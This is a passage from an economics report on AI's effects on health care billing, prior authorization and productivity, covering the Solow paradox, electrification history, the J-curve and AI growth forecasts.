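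Companies that sell scribes report much larger gains. The table also includes the five-system study by Rotenstein and colleagues.

| Estimate | Added revenue per clinician per year | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Rotenstein and colleagues | About $2,000 | Study funded by an endowment, a gift and a federal agency |
| Holmgren and colleagues | $3,044 | Researchers at the health system studied |
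| Health system using Suki | About $12,000 | Report published by Suki, a scribe company |
| Ambience Healthcare | $13,000 | Scribe company's own claim |

Private insurers usually pay more than Medicare, which may explain part of the gap. Companies also choose which customers to publicize.

The largest estimates come from insurers. In *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability*, Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues (2026) analyzed hospital claims paid by Blue Cross and Blue Shield insurers from April 2022 to March 2025. They work for Blue Health Intelligence, a data company licensed by the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association. The share of admissions billed as complex rose from 46.8 to 59.8 percent in the tenth of hospitals with the fastest growth, and from 51.2 to 55.4 percent in the others.

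Some of this gap is inevitable because the researchers chose the first group for its rapid growth. Even if every hospital's share moved up and down at random, the top tenth would show a large increase. A rise of 13 percentage points is probably too big to be only chance, but the comparison by itself does not show what caused it.

In hospitals where diagnoses of anemia from blood loss grew fastest, the share of maternity patients with that diagnosis rose from 4.0 to 12.3 percent, while the share who received a transfusion rose only from 0.8 to 1.2 percent. One insurer audited maternity cases at a hospital system where the diagnosis had grown unusually fast and judged that fewer than 20 percent met the clinical criteria for it. The added diagnoses cost the insurers an estimated $22 million over the study period.

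HFMA's *Payer study* (2026), from an association of health care finance professionals, counters that doctors treat many cases of anemia after childbirth with iron or observation, so the absence of a transfusion does not make the diagnosis wrong. The hospitals with rapid growth had also started at about half the rate of the others (4.0 percent versus 7.9), so they may previously have missed real cases. But they ended well above the others (12.3 percent versus 8.2), which catching up cannot explain.

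The widely reported figure of $2.3 billion is much less certain. It comes from a press release by the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, a federation of insurers with an interest in lower hospital bills. Outpatient care accounts for at least $1.67 billion of the total and hospital stays for about $663 million. The association says only that this spending "may be tied to" AI-enabled coding, and it does not explain how it calculated either amount.

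The link to AI is also partly circular. According to BCBSA's *Study suggests AI is boosting hospital billing*, analysts started with hospitals that were publicly known to use AI, then found others with similar billing patterns. A hospital that billed more aggressively for some other reason could therefore look like an AI user. Digital Health Insights notes that the research does not identify which AI tools the hospitals used, if any.

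AI billing may be a small part of the growth in health costs. The consulting firm PwC ranked it first among new cost pressures, but *AI was supposed to cut health care costs* (Kim, 2026) reports that labor and supplies account for more of the increase.

### Prior authorization

Insurers and doctors also dispute treatment before it happens. Under prior authorization, a doctor must get the insurer's approval for certain drugs, scans and procedures, usually by sending a form and part of the patient's record. PHTI estimates that each submission costs the provider $20 to $30 and the insurer $40 to $50. The process may reduce medical and drug spending by as much as 5 percent, so insurers have a strong reason to keep it.

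Doctors' offices now use AI to fill in insurers' approval forms, justify treatments and write appeals, while insurers use it to sort and evaluate the requests. More than half of medical and dental providers use AI for these or similar approvals, according to AJMC (2026).

PHTI's report summarizes a January 2026 workshop with federal officials and executives from hospitals, insurers, technology companies and investment firms. Several participants described "bot wars", in which automated exchanges multiply the messages about a single request. One provider complained that "bots don't get tired of asking questions" and that the queue of requests to review kept growing. These are participants' accounts, not measurements. PHTI found no evidence yet that AI had lowered the average cost of a claim once the price of the software was included.

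PHTI and the Peterson Center on Healthcare have the same executive director, according to KFF's *The Business of Health with Chip Kahn* (2026). Manatt Health's *Administrative AI* says that Manatt, a consultancy, supported the workshops. Hospitals and insurers took part in the discussion but did not produce the report.

Judging by the available figures, cheaper appeals alone would probably not overwhelm the system. Insurers initially deny about one request in ten. In Medicare Advantage, the private version of Medicare, patients and doctors appeal 12 percent of denials and win 82 percent of those appeals. At these rates, 1,000 requests lead to 100 denials and 12 appeals. If AI led doctors to appeal every denial, there would be 88 more appeals. If an appeal costs about as much as a first submission, the total cost would rise by 9 percent, which a slightly cheaper process would offset. A large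 increase in work would require many more requests, or several rounds of questions about each one.

More appeals could also help patients. If half of the extra 88 succeeded, 44 people would get treatment that their insurer had refused wrongly, or at least too hastily. Insurers would pay for that treatment, so spending might rise even as the paperwork became cheaper.

The greatest savings may come from avoiding the exchange, much as mammography screening saved time by removing a reading. Some new systems check a request against the insurer's rules during the patient's visit. In a pilot at the Cleveland Clinic, the health services company Optum reported 88 percent fewer appeals and 68 percent fewer denials for missing information, but these are the company's own results. Extending these checks to all insurers will be difficult because their rules differ. Four large insurers together require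 authorization for more than 5,000 procedure codes, but all four require it for only 3 percent of them.

### Sicker patients or better notes

Hospitals reject the claim that AI has inflated their bills. The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (August 2026) argues that patients are older and sicker, that simpler cases have moved out of hospitals, and that AI helps doctors record conditions accurately. It also says that insurers often change claims to lower-paying codes without reading the records, then reverse those decisions on appeal. Some of these insurers benefit when their own members look sicker. A federal advisory commission reported in 2025 that upcoding, or billing for more severe illness than the patient has, contributed to $40 billion in overpayments to Medicare Advantage plans.

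The association's main evidence that patients are sicker is a rise of about 5 percent in hospitals' case-mix index between 2019 and 2024. This index is an average of payment weights, which depend on the diagnoses that hospitals bill. It would also rise if hospitals coded the same patients more fully, so the increase alone doesn't show that patients got sicker. Aging is also too gradual to explain why a few hospitals changed so quickly.

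For office visits, changes in billing rules are more plausibly part of the explanation. HFMA reports that the research firm Trilliant Health found a shift toward higher-paying codes at six health systems that had announced their use of AI scribes. But the data run from 2018 to 2024, so Medicare's 2021 change to its documentation rules may have caused some of the shift.

The overall effect of AI notes and coding on health spending is uncertain, according to *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2026), published in July by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programs for Congress and has no stake in the billing dispute. AI could reduce administrative staff but also capture more billable diagnoses. Few independent studies have tested the tools' accuracy, and some tools do not keep the recordings needed to check it. The share of surveyed clinicians who used AI for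 documentation or coding rose only from 21 percent in 2024 to 28 percent in 2026, so its full effect on spending may not have appeared yet.

### What an audit could separate

Researchers cannot distinguish better documentation from inflated billing using claims alone, because both produce more high-paying codes. Suppose that 40 of a hospital's 100 patients have a complication. Before AI, the hospital bills for 30 of them and wrongly bills for two other patients. Afterwards it bills for 42 complications. Those 42 could include all 40 real complications and two wrong bills, or the same 30 real complications and 12 wrong bills.

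| | Before AI | After, if notes improved | After, if bills were inflated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complications billed | 32 | 42 | 42 |
| Real complications missed | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Complications billed wrongly | 2 | 2 | 12 |

An auditor can tell the two explanations apart by reading the patients' charts, because better notes reduce underpayments, where the hospital billed too little, while inflated billing raises overpayments.

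In *Shall we blame health IT for Medicare overpayments?* (2025), Lin and Joiner used Medicare's recovery audits to study older hospital software. Hospitals with electronic records had fewer underpayments but no clear increase in overpayments, which suggests that the software helped them bill for real conditions they had previously missed. Lin told UMass Amherst that the technology was helping hospitals collect legitimate payments.

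Another study of the same audit program points the other way. In *Do Electronic Health Record Systems Increase Medicare Reimbursements?*, Ganju, Atasoy and Pavlou (2022) used the program's gradual introduction across the country as a natural experiment. In an earlier version, they found that hospitals reported sicker patients after adopting order entry, and that audits reduced the severity they reported. This suggests some of the increase was unjustified, although cautious hospitals may also stop billing for real conditions when they expect an audit. The Carlson School of Management, where Ganju works, notes that the excess could have come from fraud or input errors.

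In late 2008 Medicare began to penalize hospitals for certain preventable complications that patients acquired during their stay, so a hospital trying to inflate its bills had no reason to report these more often. Yet Gowrisankaran, Joiner and Lin (2019), in *How do Hospitals Respond to Payment Incentives?*, found that hospitals with electronic records reported relatively more of them after the penalty began, and concluded that electronic records had mainly made it easier to code fully.

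None of these studies covers generative AI, which can add diagnoses much faster. The insurer's maternity audit covers the generative AI period, but it examined only one unusual hospital system and reports only the diagnoses that were billed. It could find overpayments but not underpayments. A fairer audit would draw random claims from hospitals with and without AI, before and after adoption, and have independent clinicians check for both kinds of error without knowing which hospitals used AI.

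Audio recordings of visits would add another check. Dai and colleagues recommend random audits that compare the recording with the signed note. If neither the recording nor the rest of the chart supports a diagnosis in the note, the software or the doctor probably added it without justification. Hospitals and insurers would have to agree to keep the recordings long enough for audits and to protect patients' privacy.

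Even completely accurate coding can raise spending when patients receive no additional care. Gowrisankaran and colleagues estimated that Medicare would pay $1.04 billion more a year if all hospitals coded like the early adopters of electronic records. Participants in PHTI's workshop generally favored lowering the prices of medical services to offset such increases. A price cut could return the average hospital's revenue to its old level, but each hospital would still lose money if it stopped coding fully, so the software and the work of checking it would remain.

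## Economic history: why gains from electricity and computers came late

In most US counties, hospitals that installed advanced record software still had higher costs years later. Economists had already noticed a similar delay across the whole economy. In July 1987 Robert Solow, whose growth model underlies the calculation of total factor productivity (TFP), wrote in the New York Times Book Review, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Economists call this the Solow paradox.

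### The slowdown Solow had in mind

American productivity growth had been weak for about 15 years when Solow wrote. Figures for private nonfarm business in David (2000), *Understanding Digital Technology’s Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, imply that output per hour grew by 3.1 percent a year from 1950 to 1972 and by 1.3 percent from 1972 to 1988. That slowdown lengthens the time output per hour takes to double from 23 years to more than 50. Total factor productivity growth fell from nearly 2 percent a year to about 0.35 percent. Meanwhile, computers had spread from air-conditioned rooms to the desks of secretaries and shipping clerks.

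From 1988 to 1996, growth in U.S. output per hour slowed again, to 0.8 percent a year. Later revisions, which began to count software as investment, raised that figure somewhat. Growth then rose to 2.8 percent a year from 1995 to 2004 and fell to 1.3 percent from 2005 to 2015, according to a 2017 paper by the economist Chad Syverson. Syverson (2022), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, reports that growth slowed after 2004 in 27 of 32 countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies.

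An explanation of the paradox therefore has to account for a delay of about two decades and, ideally, for why the faster growth lasted only about a decade.

### One big motor, then many small ones

The economic historian Paul David proposed the best-known explanation in a 1990 article, *The Dynamo and the Computer*. Factories had needed about 40 years to get much out of electricity, and he argued that computers might follow a similar course.

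A typical factory of the early 1880s had one steam engine or water wheel. It turned long shafts that hung from the ceiling on every floor, and leather belts carried the motion down to the machines. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine 1983) describes the drawbacks. All the shafts turned all day, even if only a few machines were running, and turning them used between a third and three quarters of the engine's power. A broken shaft could stop a whole room. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, whatever the order of the work, and their operators had to fill the oilers every day and occasionally realign the belts.

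The first factories to electrify usually replaced the steam engine with a large motor and kept everything else, including the shafts that carried power to the machines. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, a single motor drove 1,200 looms. The owners could now use power from a dam upriver, but the shafts still wasted energy and still determined where each loom stood.

Saving energy could not have lowered production costs much, because fuel or purchased electricity made up only 0.5 to 3 percent of the cost of a product. In the 1890s some factories divided their machines into groups, each with its own motor and a short shaft, which typically cut coal use by 20 to 25 percent. Even where fuel was 3 percent of total cost, using 25 percent less of it lowered that total by only 0.75 percent.

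The larger gains came from unit drive, in which every machine has its own motor. Each motor had to meet its machine's peak demand, so a factory could need five to seven times as much motor capacity as when groups of machines shared a motor, and the equipment usually cost more. But once the shafts were gone, managers could arrange the machines in the order of the work, run cranes overhead, and rearrange one department without stopping the others. New buildings could be lighter and have a single story. In 1901 the engineering professor F. B. Crocker summarized manufacturers' reports that electric driving often raised output by 20 to 30 percent with the same floor space, machines and workers. Enthusiasts probably supplied many of those reports, but even a tenth of that gain would have been worth more than the fuel.

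By 1904 most engineers who wrote on the subject expected unit drive to become standard for nearly all large machines. Yet the gains did not appear in national figures until the 1920s. The table combines data from Devine and from David and Wright's *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (1999).

| Year | Electric share of power for factory machines | Manufacturing output per hour (1899 = 100) |
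|---|---|---|
| 1899 | Under 5% | 100 |
| 1909 | 25% | 114 |
| 1919 | Just over 50% | 128 |
| 1929 | Nearly 80% | 220 |

Over 20 years, half of the power for machinery became electric, but output per hour rose by only 28 percent. Over the next ten years, output per hour rose by 72 percent. Capital also became more productive, and total factor productivity in manufacturing grew by more than 5 percent a year from 1919 to 1929, after growing by less than 1 percent a year for about three decades.

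David and Wright attribute much of the delay to old factories that still worked. An owner with a serviceable building full of shafts had little reason to tear it down for a better layout. Electricity also became much cheaper after about 1914, and the investment boom of the 1920s let firms build new plants around unit drive.

Electricity was only one cause of the surge in manufacturing productivity in the 1920s. War and then legislation ended mass immigration from Europe, and factory wages rose 50 to 70 percent relative to other prices over a decade. Employers responded by hiring more carefully and keeping workers longer. The assembly line spread in the same years. David and Wright think these changes reinforced each other. Productivity growth accelerated in 13 of 14 major groups of manufacturing industries, which is consistent with causes that affected all of them. But nobody knows how large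 the surge would have been with electricity alone, which limits what we can infer from it about computers.

### Why computers took so long

Computers may simply have been too small a part of the economy to matter. In growth accounting, an input's contribution to growth is its share of income multiplied by its own growth rate. David cites estimates by the economist Daniel Sichel for 1987 to 1993, in which hardware earned about 0.9 percent of income and grew by 17 percent a year, and software earned 0.7 percent and grew by 15 percent:

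**(0.9% × 17%) + (0.7% × 15%) ≈ 0.26 percentage points of growth a year**

This explanation fits what happened next. Businesses kept buying computers until the stock was no longer small, and in 2000 Sichel and Stephen Oliner attributed about two thirds of the acceleration of the late 1990s to making and using information technology. But it does not explain the earlier slowdown. The small but fast-growing stock of computers still added a little to growth, so something else must have reduced growth by much more.

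Another possibility is that output grew faster than the statistics showed. Cash machines let customers withdraw money after the bank has closed, but this improvement may not appear in the bank's measured output. In the 1990s a commission led by the economist Michael Boskin concluded that the US consumer price index overstated inflation by 1.1 percentage points a year, which would make real growth look lower than it was.

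David checked whether errors in the price indexes were large enough to explain the slowdown. His preferred measure of TFP growth, which adjusts for the quality of labor and capital, fell from about 1.4 percent a year in 1929–1966 to 0.04 percent in 1966–1989. Correcting for the errors adds 0.6 to 1.1 points to the later figure, which raises it to 1.14 percent at most, still below the earlier rate. This calculation generously assumes that the indexes were accurate until 1966. If they had been equally wrong in both periods, correcting them would raise both figures and leave the slowdown as large as before.

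The same problem affects the argument that the slowdown reflects a shift toward services, whose output is harder to measure. According to David, the shift explains at most about 12 percent of the slowdown in output per hour. He thought new products were a better explanation, because statisticians tend to add them to price indexes only after their steepest price cuts. He roughly calculated that new products rose from about 9 percent of the items in an American supermarket in 1975 to 46 percent in 1992. It is unclear how much this distorted measured growth, since many of them were only new varieties of products such as breakfast cereal.

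Firms may also have misallocated their spending on computers. In a 1993 review of the paradox, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson considered whether managers had bought systems that did not help, or whether the systems had helped firms take customers from rivals without adding to total output, as in contest automation.

David favored slow complementary investment as the explanation. Firms had bought computers but had not yet trained people to use them or reorganized around them, much like the mill owners who put a motor on the old shafts. He did not think this ruled out the other explanations, since a long transition also produces failed experiments, which waste money, and new products, which statisticians undercount.

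### Evidence from individual firms

Comparisons between firms are more informative than national figures, which cannot settle the question because too many other things changed at the same time. Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt (2003), in *Computing Productivity*, studied 527 large US firms from 1987 to 1994. Over one year, firms that added more computers gained about as much output as expected from the cost of the equipment. Over five to seven years, the gain was up to five times as large.

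Ordinary equipment should not show this pattern, since a new truck carries as much in its first year as in its fifth. Brynjolfsson and Hitt concluded that the extra gain came from organizational changes that firms made around the computers over several years. Errors in the data on computers may explain some of the pattern, because they distort one-year changes more than longer ones. Well-managed firms may also have bought more computers and improved for other reasons. And since a firm that takes business from a rival looks more productive in its own accounts, the study cannot fully rule out the contest explanation.

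Nicholas Bloom, Raffaella Sadun and John Van Reenen (2012) asked why Europe, which could buy the same computers, missed the American productivity acceleration after 1995. In *Americans Do IT Better*, they compared British workplaces owned by American multinationals with those owned by other multinationals. The American-owned workplaces got more output from their information technology, especially in the industries that had led the US acceleration, such as retail and wholesale trade. When an American firm took over a British workplace, the productivity of the workplace's technology rose more than it did after a takeover by a non-American firm.

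Using a survey of management practices, they attributed most of the American advantage to stricter ways of promoting, rewarding and dismissing staff. The takeovers are not a perfect experiment, because buyers choose which workplaces to acquire. Still, the location and many of the staff stayed the same while the management changed, so it is hard to attribute the advantage to computers alone.

### The productivity J-curve

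In *The Productivity J-Curve*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018) explain how this delay affects the statistics. When a firm buys a machine, national accountants record it as investment, which is part of the country's output. When the firm pays its own staff to redesign their work around the machine, the accountants generally record the hours but no output, even though the redesign will be useful for years.

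For example, suppose 100 workers make 100 units a year. Five of them then spend a year redesigning the work, so measured output falls to 95. If the redesign is worth the five units they would have made, true output is still 100. The following year the five return to production and, thanks to the redesign, the 100 workers make 110 units.

| | Before | During the redesign | After |
|---|---|---|---|
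| Units made | 100 | 95 | 110 |
| Value of the redesign work, in units | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| True output | 100 | 100 | 110 |
| Measured growth | – | −5% | +15.8% |
| True growth | – | 0% | +10% |

Measured growth is too low at first and too high later, so a graph of the error over time looks roughly like a J. Both measures rise by 10 percent from start to finish, so in this example the J-curve affects when the gain appears in the statistics but not its final size.

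The size and timing of the dip also depend on who does the redesign. If the 100 workers keep making 100 units and redesign their work in unpaid evenings, the statistics show no dip, because nobody records the extra hours. The redesign is still just as much an investment, but the employees make it instead of the firm.

For TFP, the error has two parts. In simplified form:

**true TFP growth − measured TFP growth ≈ (i × growth in uncounted investment) − (k × growth in uncounted capital)**

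Here *i* is uncounted investment as a share of output, and *k* is the share of output that the accumulated uncounted capital earns. When a technology is new, investment grows quickly while the accumulated stock is still small, so measured growth is too low. Later the stock helps firms produce more, but statisticians cannot see it and credit the increase to TFP, so measured growth is too high. Once investment and the stock both stop growing, the error disappears, even though firms still have the intangible capital.

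Nobody records the value of the training and reorganization that accompany computers, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate it from share prices. If investors value a firm at $3 million more for every $1 million of computers it owns, the other $2 million may be the value of that training and reorganization. But it may also reflect monopoly power or overpriced shares, which the method would wrongly count as useful capital.

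Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that true TFP was 11.3 percent higher than the official figure at the end of 2004 and 15.9 percent higher at the end of 2017. Most of the gap comes from software. The gap widened by only about 0.3 percent a year between those dates, while growth in output per hour fell by about 1.5 percentage points after 2004. Uncounted investment could therefore explain at most a fifth of that slowdown, and probably less, because the gap had also been widening before 2004. They found "small but growing" effects for AI itself.

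### AI in American factories

The firm in the accounting example loses nothing real, because the five missing units went into a redesign of equal value. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* that AI can also cause real losses. They worked with the US Census Bureau to collect data on AI use in manufacturing for 2017 and 2021. This was before generative AI, so the technology mostly inspected products by camera or predicted machine failures. Few plants relied on it, and *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that 22.8 percent of plants used any AI as of 2021.

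The researchers scored each plant on how heavily it used AI. Among otherwise similar plants, those scoring one standard deviation higher had 1.33 percent lower total factor productivity on average. This may understate the loss, because well-run plants are more likely to adopt a new technology early and tend to be more productive anyway.

To get around this, McElheran and colleagues used a survey question about obstacles to AI to compare managers who named a lack of AI expertise with those who did not. This comparison isolates the effect of AI if such expertise affects productivity only by making AI use more likely. By this method, an equally large difference in AI use lowered TFP by about 44 percent.

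That figure applies only to plants that adopted AI because they happened to have the expertise, about 3 percent of the sample. Even for them, its exact size deserves little weight. Plants that did not report a lack of expertise used AI only about 8 percent more than the others, and the method scales up the difference in productivity to account for that small gap, so a small flaw in the assumption would cause a large error in the result. When the researchers instead followed the same businesses from 2012 to 2017, the loss was about 2 percent, though that approach tends to underestimate effects. All three methods show a loss, but their estimates of its size differ widely.

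Changes inside the plants help explain the losses. AI use led to more half-finished goods on the factory floor, more industrial robots and fewer workers. Older plants also abandoned routines that had worked well, such as reviewing performance figures with frontline employees. Based on an earlier estimate of what such routines are worth, abandoning them accounts for roughly half of the older plants' loss. When managers stop consulting machine operators after adopting AI, some of the lost output is not an investment of any kind.

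Performance later improved. Firms that used AI in 2017 had faster growth in sales, employment and output per hour through 2021 than firms that did not, and younger firms gained the most. But these figures cover only firms that survived. If ten firms adopt AI, two close and eight recover, the average for the eight overstates how well AI worked for all ten. The data also end too early to show whether the gains outweighed the earlier losses.

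### Brief gains, narrow gains

The economist Robert Gordon accepts that computers raised productivity but thinks the main gains are over. In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), he estimates that US total factor productivity grew by 1.89 percent a year from 1920 to 1970, as electricity and the internal combustion engine transformed factories and homes. It grew by 0.57 percent a year from 1970 to 1994, 1.03 percent from 1994 to 2004 and 0.40 percent over the following decade. The extra half point a year from 1994 to 2004 left output about 5 percent higher than it would have been, and Gordon thinks that was roughly the whole gain from the office computer and the early internet.

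Productivity gains from the older technologies came unevenly, though. Chicago Booth's *Why Hasn't Technology Sped Up Productivity?* describes 25 years of slow growth after the electric motor and the combustion engine appeared, followed by a decade of growth at twice the rate from 1915. Syverson pointed out in 2013 that growth slowed again after 1924 and picked up in the 1930s. A slowdown after ten years of fast growth therefore doesn't prove that a technology has no more gains to offer or that a second surge will follow, and one precedent is a weak basis for a forecast.

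In *Return of the Solow Paradox?* (2014), Daron Acemoglu and four co-authors questioned whether computers had made the industries that used them more productive. They compared US manufacturing industries that invested heavily in information technology with those that invested less. Productivity appeared to grow faster in the heavy investors, but much of the difference came from the industries that make computers. Without those, the evidence for faster growth was limited, depended on the measure and disappeared after the late 1990s.

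The limited productivity gains in the study of manufacturing came with falling output. An industry whose output drops from 100 to 90 while its hours drop from 100 to 80 has raised output per hour by 12.5 percent, but it is hardly an example of cheap computing leading to growth. This is strong evidence against expecting all computer users to follow the factories of the 1920s, when output and productivity rose together. It does less to weaken the firm-level evidence, because Bloom and his co-authors found the largest American advantage in industries such as retail and wholesale trade, which the manufacturing study left out.

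### What would refute the J-curve

A theory that gains will come later is hard to disprove while people are still waiting for them. *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026), a framework for scoring how much firms could gain from AI, calls the J-curve "the definitive answer" to the question of where the returns are, and describes a lag that can last 20 to 30 years. With a lag that long, the theory is consistent with weak growth in 2026 and even in 2040.

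The claim that uncounted investment is hiding AI's gains can be tested, because someone must spend working time on that investment. If AI has already raised true output by 3 percent and none of the increase appears in the statistics, uncounted investment must have grown by about 3 percent of output, equivalent to more than an hour of every 40-hour week. Time diaries and employers' records of training and reorganization should show this work. If they show only ten minutes a week, most of the supposed hidden gain does not exist.

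Researchers could also set a date for testing the J-curve. If it holds for industrial AI, plants that adopted AI in 2017 should be more productive by 2027 than similar plants that did not, counting those that closed. The firms that did the most training and redesign should have gained the most. If the adopters were still behind after ten years, the J-curve would have failed for industrial AI. If firms that just bought the software had done equally well, there might be a delay, but complementary investment would not explain it. Ten years is a judgment, and electrification took longer. But a forecast that relies on a lag without giving its length cannot be proved wrong, so it is of little use for planning.

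### Is AI in the figures for 2026?

American productivity growth has recovered. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), published on December 8, output per hour in nonfarm businesses grew by 2.3 percent a year from the end of 2019 to the third quarter of 2026, compared with 1.5 percent a year from 2007 to 2019. Output per hour is now about 5 percent higher than it would have been at the old rate. In the third quarter it grew at an annual rate of 4.9 percent, the fastest since 2020, while hours worked did not increase.

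Economists disagree about whether AI is responsible. Brynjolfsson argued in the Financial Times early in 2026 that the US was moving from the investment phase of the J-curve to the phase when gains become visible. Around the same time, Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo Global Management, adapted Solow's line and wrote that AI was everywhere except in the economic data.

The third-quarter figures seem to support Brynjolfsson, but a single quarter is weak evidence. The Bureau of Labor Statistics had first estimated the quarter's growth at 3.6 percent. Over the year to the third quarter, output per hour rose 2.4 percent, close to the average of 2.2 percent since 1947. The period of faster growth since 2019 also includes almost three years before ChatGPT appeared. The growth is uneven too, since output per hour in manufacturing fell 0.1 percent over the last year.

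AI can also raise these figures without making its users more productive. Building a data center adds to output whether or not anyone benefits from its computers. Once the computers are running, they can raise output per hour without raising TFP, as Bob's excavator did. Mutikani (2026) writes in *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher* that economists and policymakers expect AI spending to produce significant future productivity gains.

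The survey by Lazer and colleagues implies that reported time savings amount to at most about 5 percent of working time across the US workforce, which is close to the extra output per hour since 2019. But the match may be a coincidence, since people tend to overestimate the time they save and the Danish job records showed no effect. AI probably explains part of the recent growth, but the national totals cannot show how much. Faster TFP growth in the industries that use AI most would be much better evidence if it lasted after the construction boom ended.

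## Forecast models: where added work changes the numbers

National statistics can't yet separate AI's contribution from other causes of growth, so many forecasters start from individual tasks, estimating how many AI will affect and how much cheaper it will make each one. Added work can change both estimates, but it affects growth forecasts and job forecasts differently.

### Acemoglu's calculation

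The debate starts from *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) by Daron Acemoglu, who also co-wrote the model of displacement and new tasks. He relies on Hulten's theorem, a result from 1978. Suppose one task accounts for 5 percent of an economy's costs and becomes 10 percent cheaper. The economy can then produce the same output with 0.5 percent fewer resources, so total factor productivity (TFP) rises by about 0.5 percent. For many tasks together:

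**TFP gain ≈ share of the economy's tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks**

Acemoglu estimates that within ten years AI will affect 4.6 percent of tasks, weighted by their value, and make them 14.4 percent cheaper on average. Multiplying the two gives a gain in total factor productivity of 0.66 percent over the decade, or less than 0.07 percentage points a year. In a $30 trillion economy, the gain would be worth about $200 billion a year by the end of the decade.

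In *AI and Growth*, Aghion and Bunel (2024) explain where these numbers come from. One study found that language models could greatly speed up tasks worth 19.9 percent of GDP. Another, on computer vision, found that firms would profit from using AI in only 23 percent of the tasks it could do. Multiplying the two shares gives tasks worth 4.6 percent of GDP. The estimated saving on labor in those tasks is 27 percent, the average from an experiment with professionals who used ChatGPT (40 percent) and one with customer service agents (14 percent). Wages make up a little over half the cost of the affected tasks, so the labor saving lowers their total cost by 14.4 percent.

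Acemoglu has not raised his estimate since. *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the 'brainless' AI discourse* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives it as roughly 0.55 percent over the next decade. The essay *Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that he leaves out AI's effect on research, which could matter more than cheaper office work.

### Higher estimates from the same formula

Aghion and Bunel use Acemoglu's formula and get a gain about ten times as large.

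| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP in tasks AI could speed up | 19.9% | 60% | 3.0 |
| Share of those tasks where using AI pays | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
| Saving on labor | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Labor's share of cost | 53% | 57% | 1.1 |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | 10.4 |

Their 60 percent comes from a study that rated the abilities each job requires instead of its individual tasks. They raise the share of tasks where AI is cost-effective because computing has been getting about 22 percent cheaper each year, whereas Acemoglu keeps that share fixed. Their estimate of labor savings includes the trial in which programmers finished a set JavaScript task 55.8 percent faster, which Acemoglu left out because the task was so narrow. Other defensible inputs give estimates from 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year.

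MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* also attributes the disagreement among forecasters to their inputs. They disagree mostly about how many tasks AI will affect, not how much time it will save on each. Checking AI's output mainly changes the time saved, so even perfect data on checking would leave most of the disagreement unresolved.

Aghion and Bunel also base an estimate on earlier technologies. If AI raises productivity growth as much as electricity did in Europe in the 1920s, it will add 1.3 percentage points a year. If it matches the American computer boom, it will add 0.8. These figures need no deduction for checking or retraining, because the national statistics behind them already reflect whatever time firms lost to both.

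*Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) uses data from 100,000 real conversations. Anthropic had its AI model, Claude, estimate how long each task had taken and how long a professional would have needed without AI. By these estimates, the average task would have taken about 90 minutes without AI, and AI saved about 80 percent of the time. Anthropic estimates that if everyone in the US used the same models for such tasks within ten years, labor productivity would grow by an extra 1.8 percent a year and TFP by about 1.1 percent. According to *AI Economics* (2026), Acemoglu's and Anthropic's estimates differ by a factor of roughly 16. Anthropic assumes a much larger saving per task and assumes that AI will be used wherever it can help, not just in the 23 percent of cases where Acemoglu expects it to be profitable.

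*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) accounts for improvement in AI models. In its experiments with consultants, data analysts and managers, each year of model progress cut task time by 8 percent. If this trend continues, productivity on affected tasks rises by 175 percent after ten years. Multiplying that gain by the share of tasks affected (19.9 percent) and the labor share (57 percent) gives a total gain of about 20 percent.

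That is too high, because the formula uses a cost saving and 175 percent is an increase in speed. Someone who works 2.75 times as fast saves 64 percent of the time, which would give a total gain of about 7 percent. Labor in these tasks is 11 percent of all costs (19.9% × 57%), so even if AI did that work for nothing, the economy could produce at most 13 percent more with the same mix of tasks.

### Forecasts made in 2026

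Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2026), in *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence*, make separate projections for 65 US industries and find that AI could add up to 0.9 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth. The projected gains are largest in knowledge-intensive services and smallest in manual work. Oxford Economics, a consultancy, expects generative AI to make the US economy about 3.5 percent more productive over the next decade. It reports that published estimates of the long-run gain range from around 1 percent to more than 12 percent.

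The widest range of forecasts comes from a single model in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute. The paper varies how much cognitive work AI takes over by 2030.

| Scenario | Output by 2030 | Labor by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Modest | Less than half a point of extra GDP growth | Unemployment up 0.1 points |
| Substantial | GDP up 8% | Cognitive employment down 4% |
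| Extreme | GDP growth of 15% a year | Nearly one in five cognitive workers unemployed |

In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, and labor's share of income falls from 60 to 45 percent. In a survey for the paper, the median American adult's answers fit the substantial scenario.

### Checking lowers the saving per task

In Acemoglu's formula, checking reduces the saving on labor. Suppose an employee needs an hour to write a report, and AI cuts that by 27 percent, or 16 minutes. If the draft is longer or less reliable than before, and a colleague spends five and a half more minutes reviewing it, the net saving is under 11 minutes, or 18 percent of the original hour. If the same happened in every affected task:

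**4.6% × 18% × 53% ≈ 0.44%**

The TFP gain over ten years falls by a third, from 0.66 to 0.44 percent.

Trials normally count the time employees spend writing prompts, reading the output and correcting it, so the 27 percent is already net of that work. A forecaster should subtract only the work passed to other people, such as a colleague's review or a repair months later.

Forecasters can also count low use of a tool twice. For the scribe Nabla, a forecaster can multiply the 30 percent saving on the notes it drafted by an assumed rate of use, or use the 9.5 percent saving across all notes unchanged. The 9.5 percent already reflects how often Nabla was used, so multiplying it by a rate of use would make the saving much too small.

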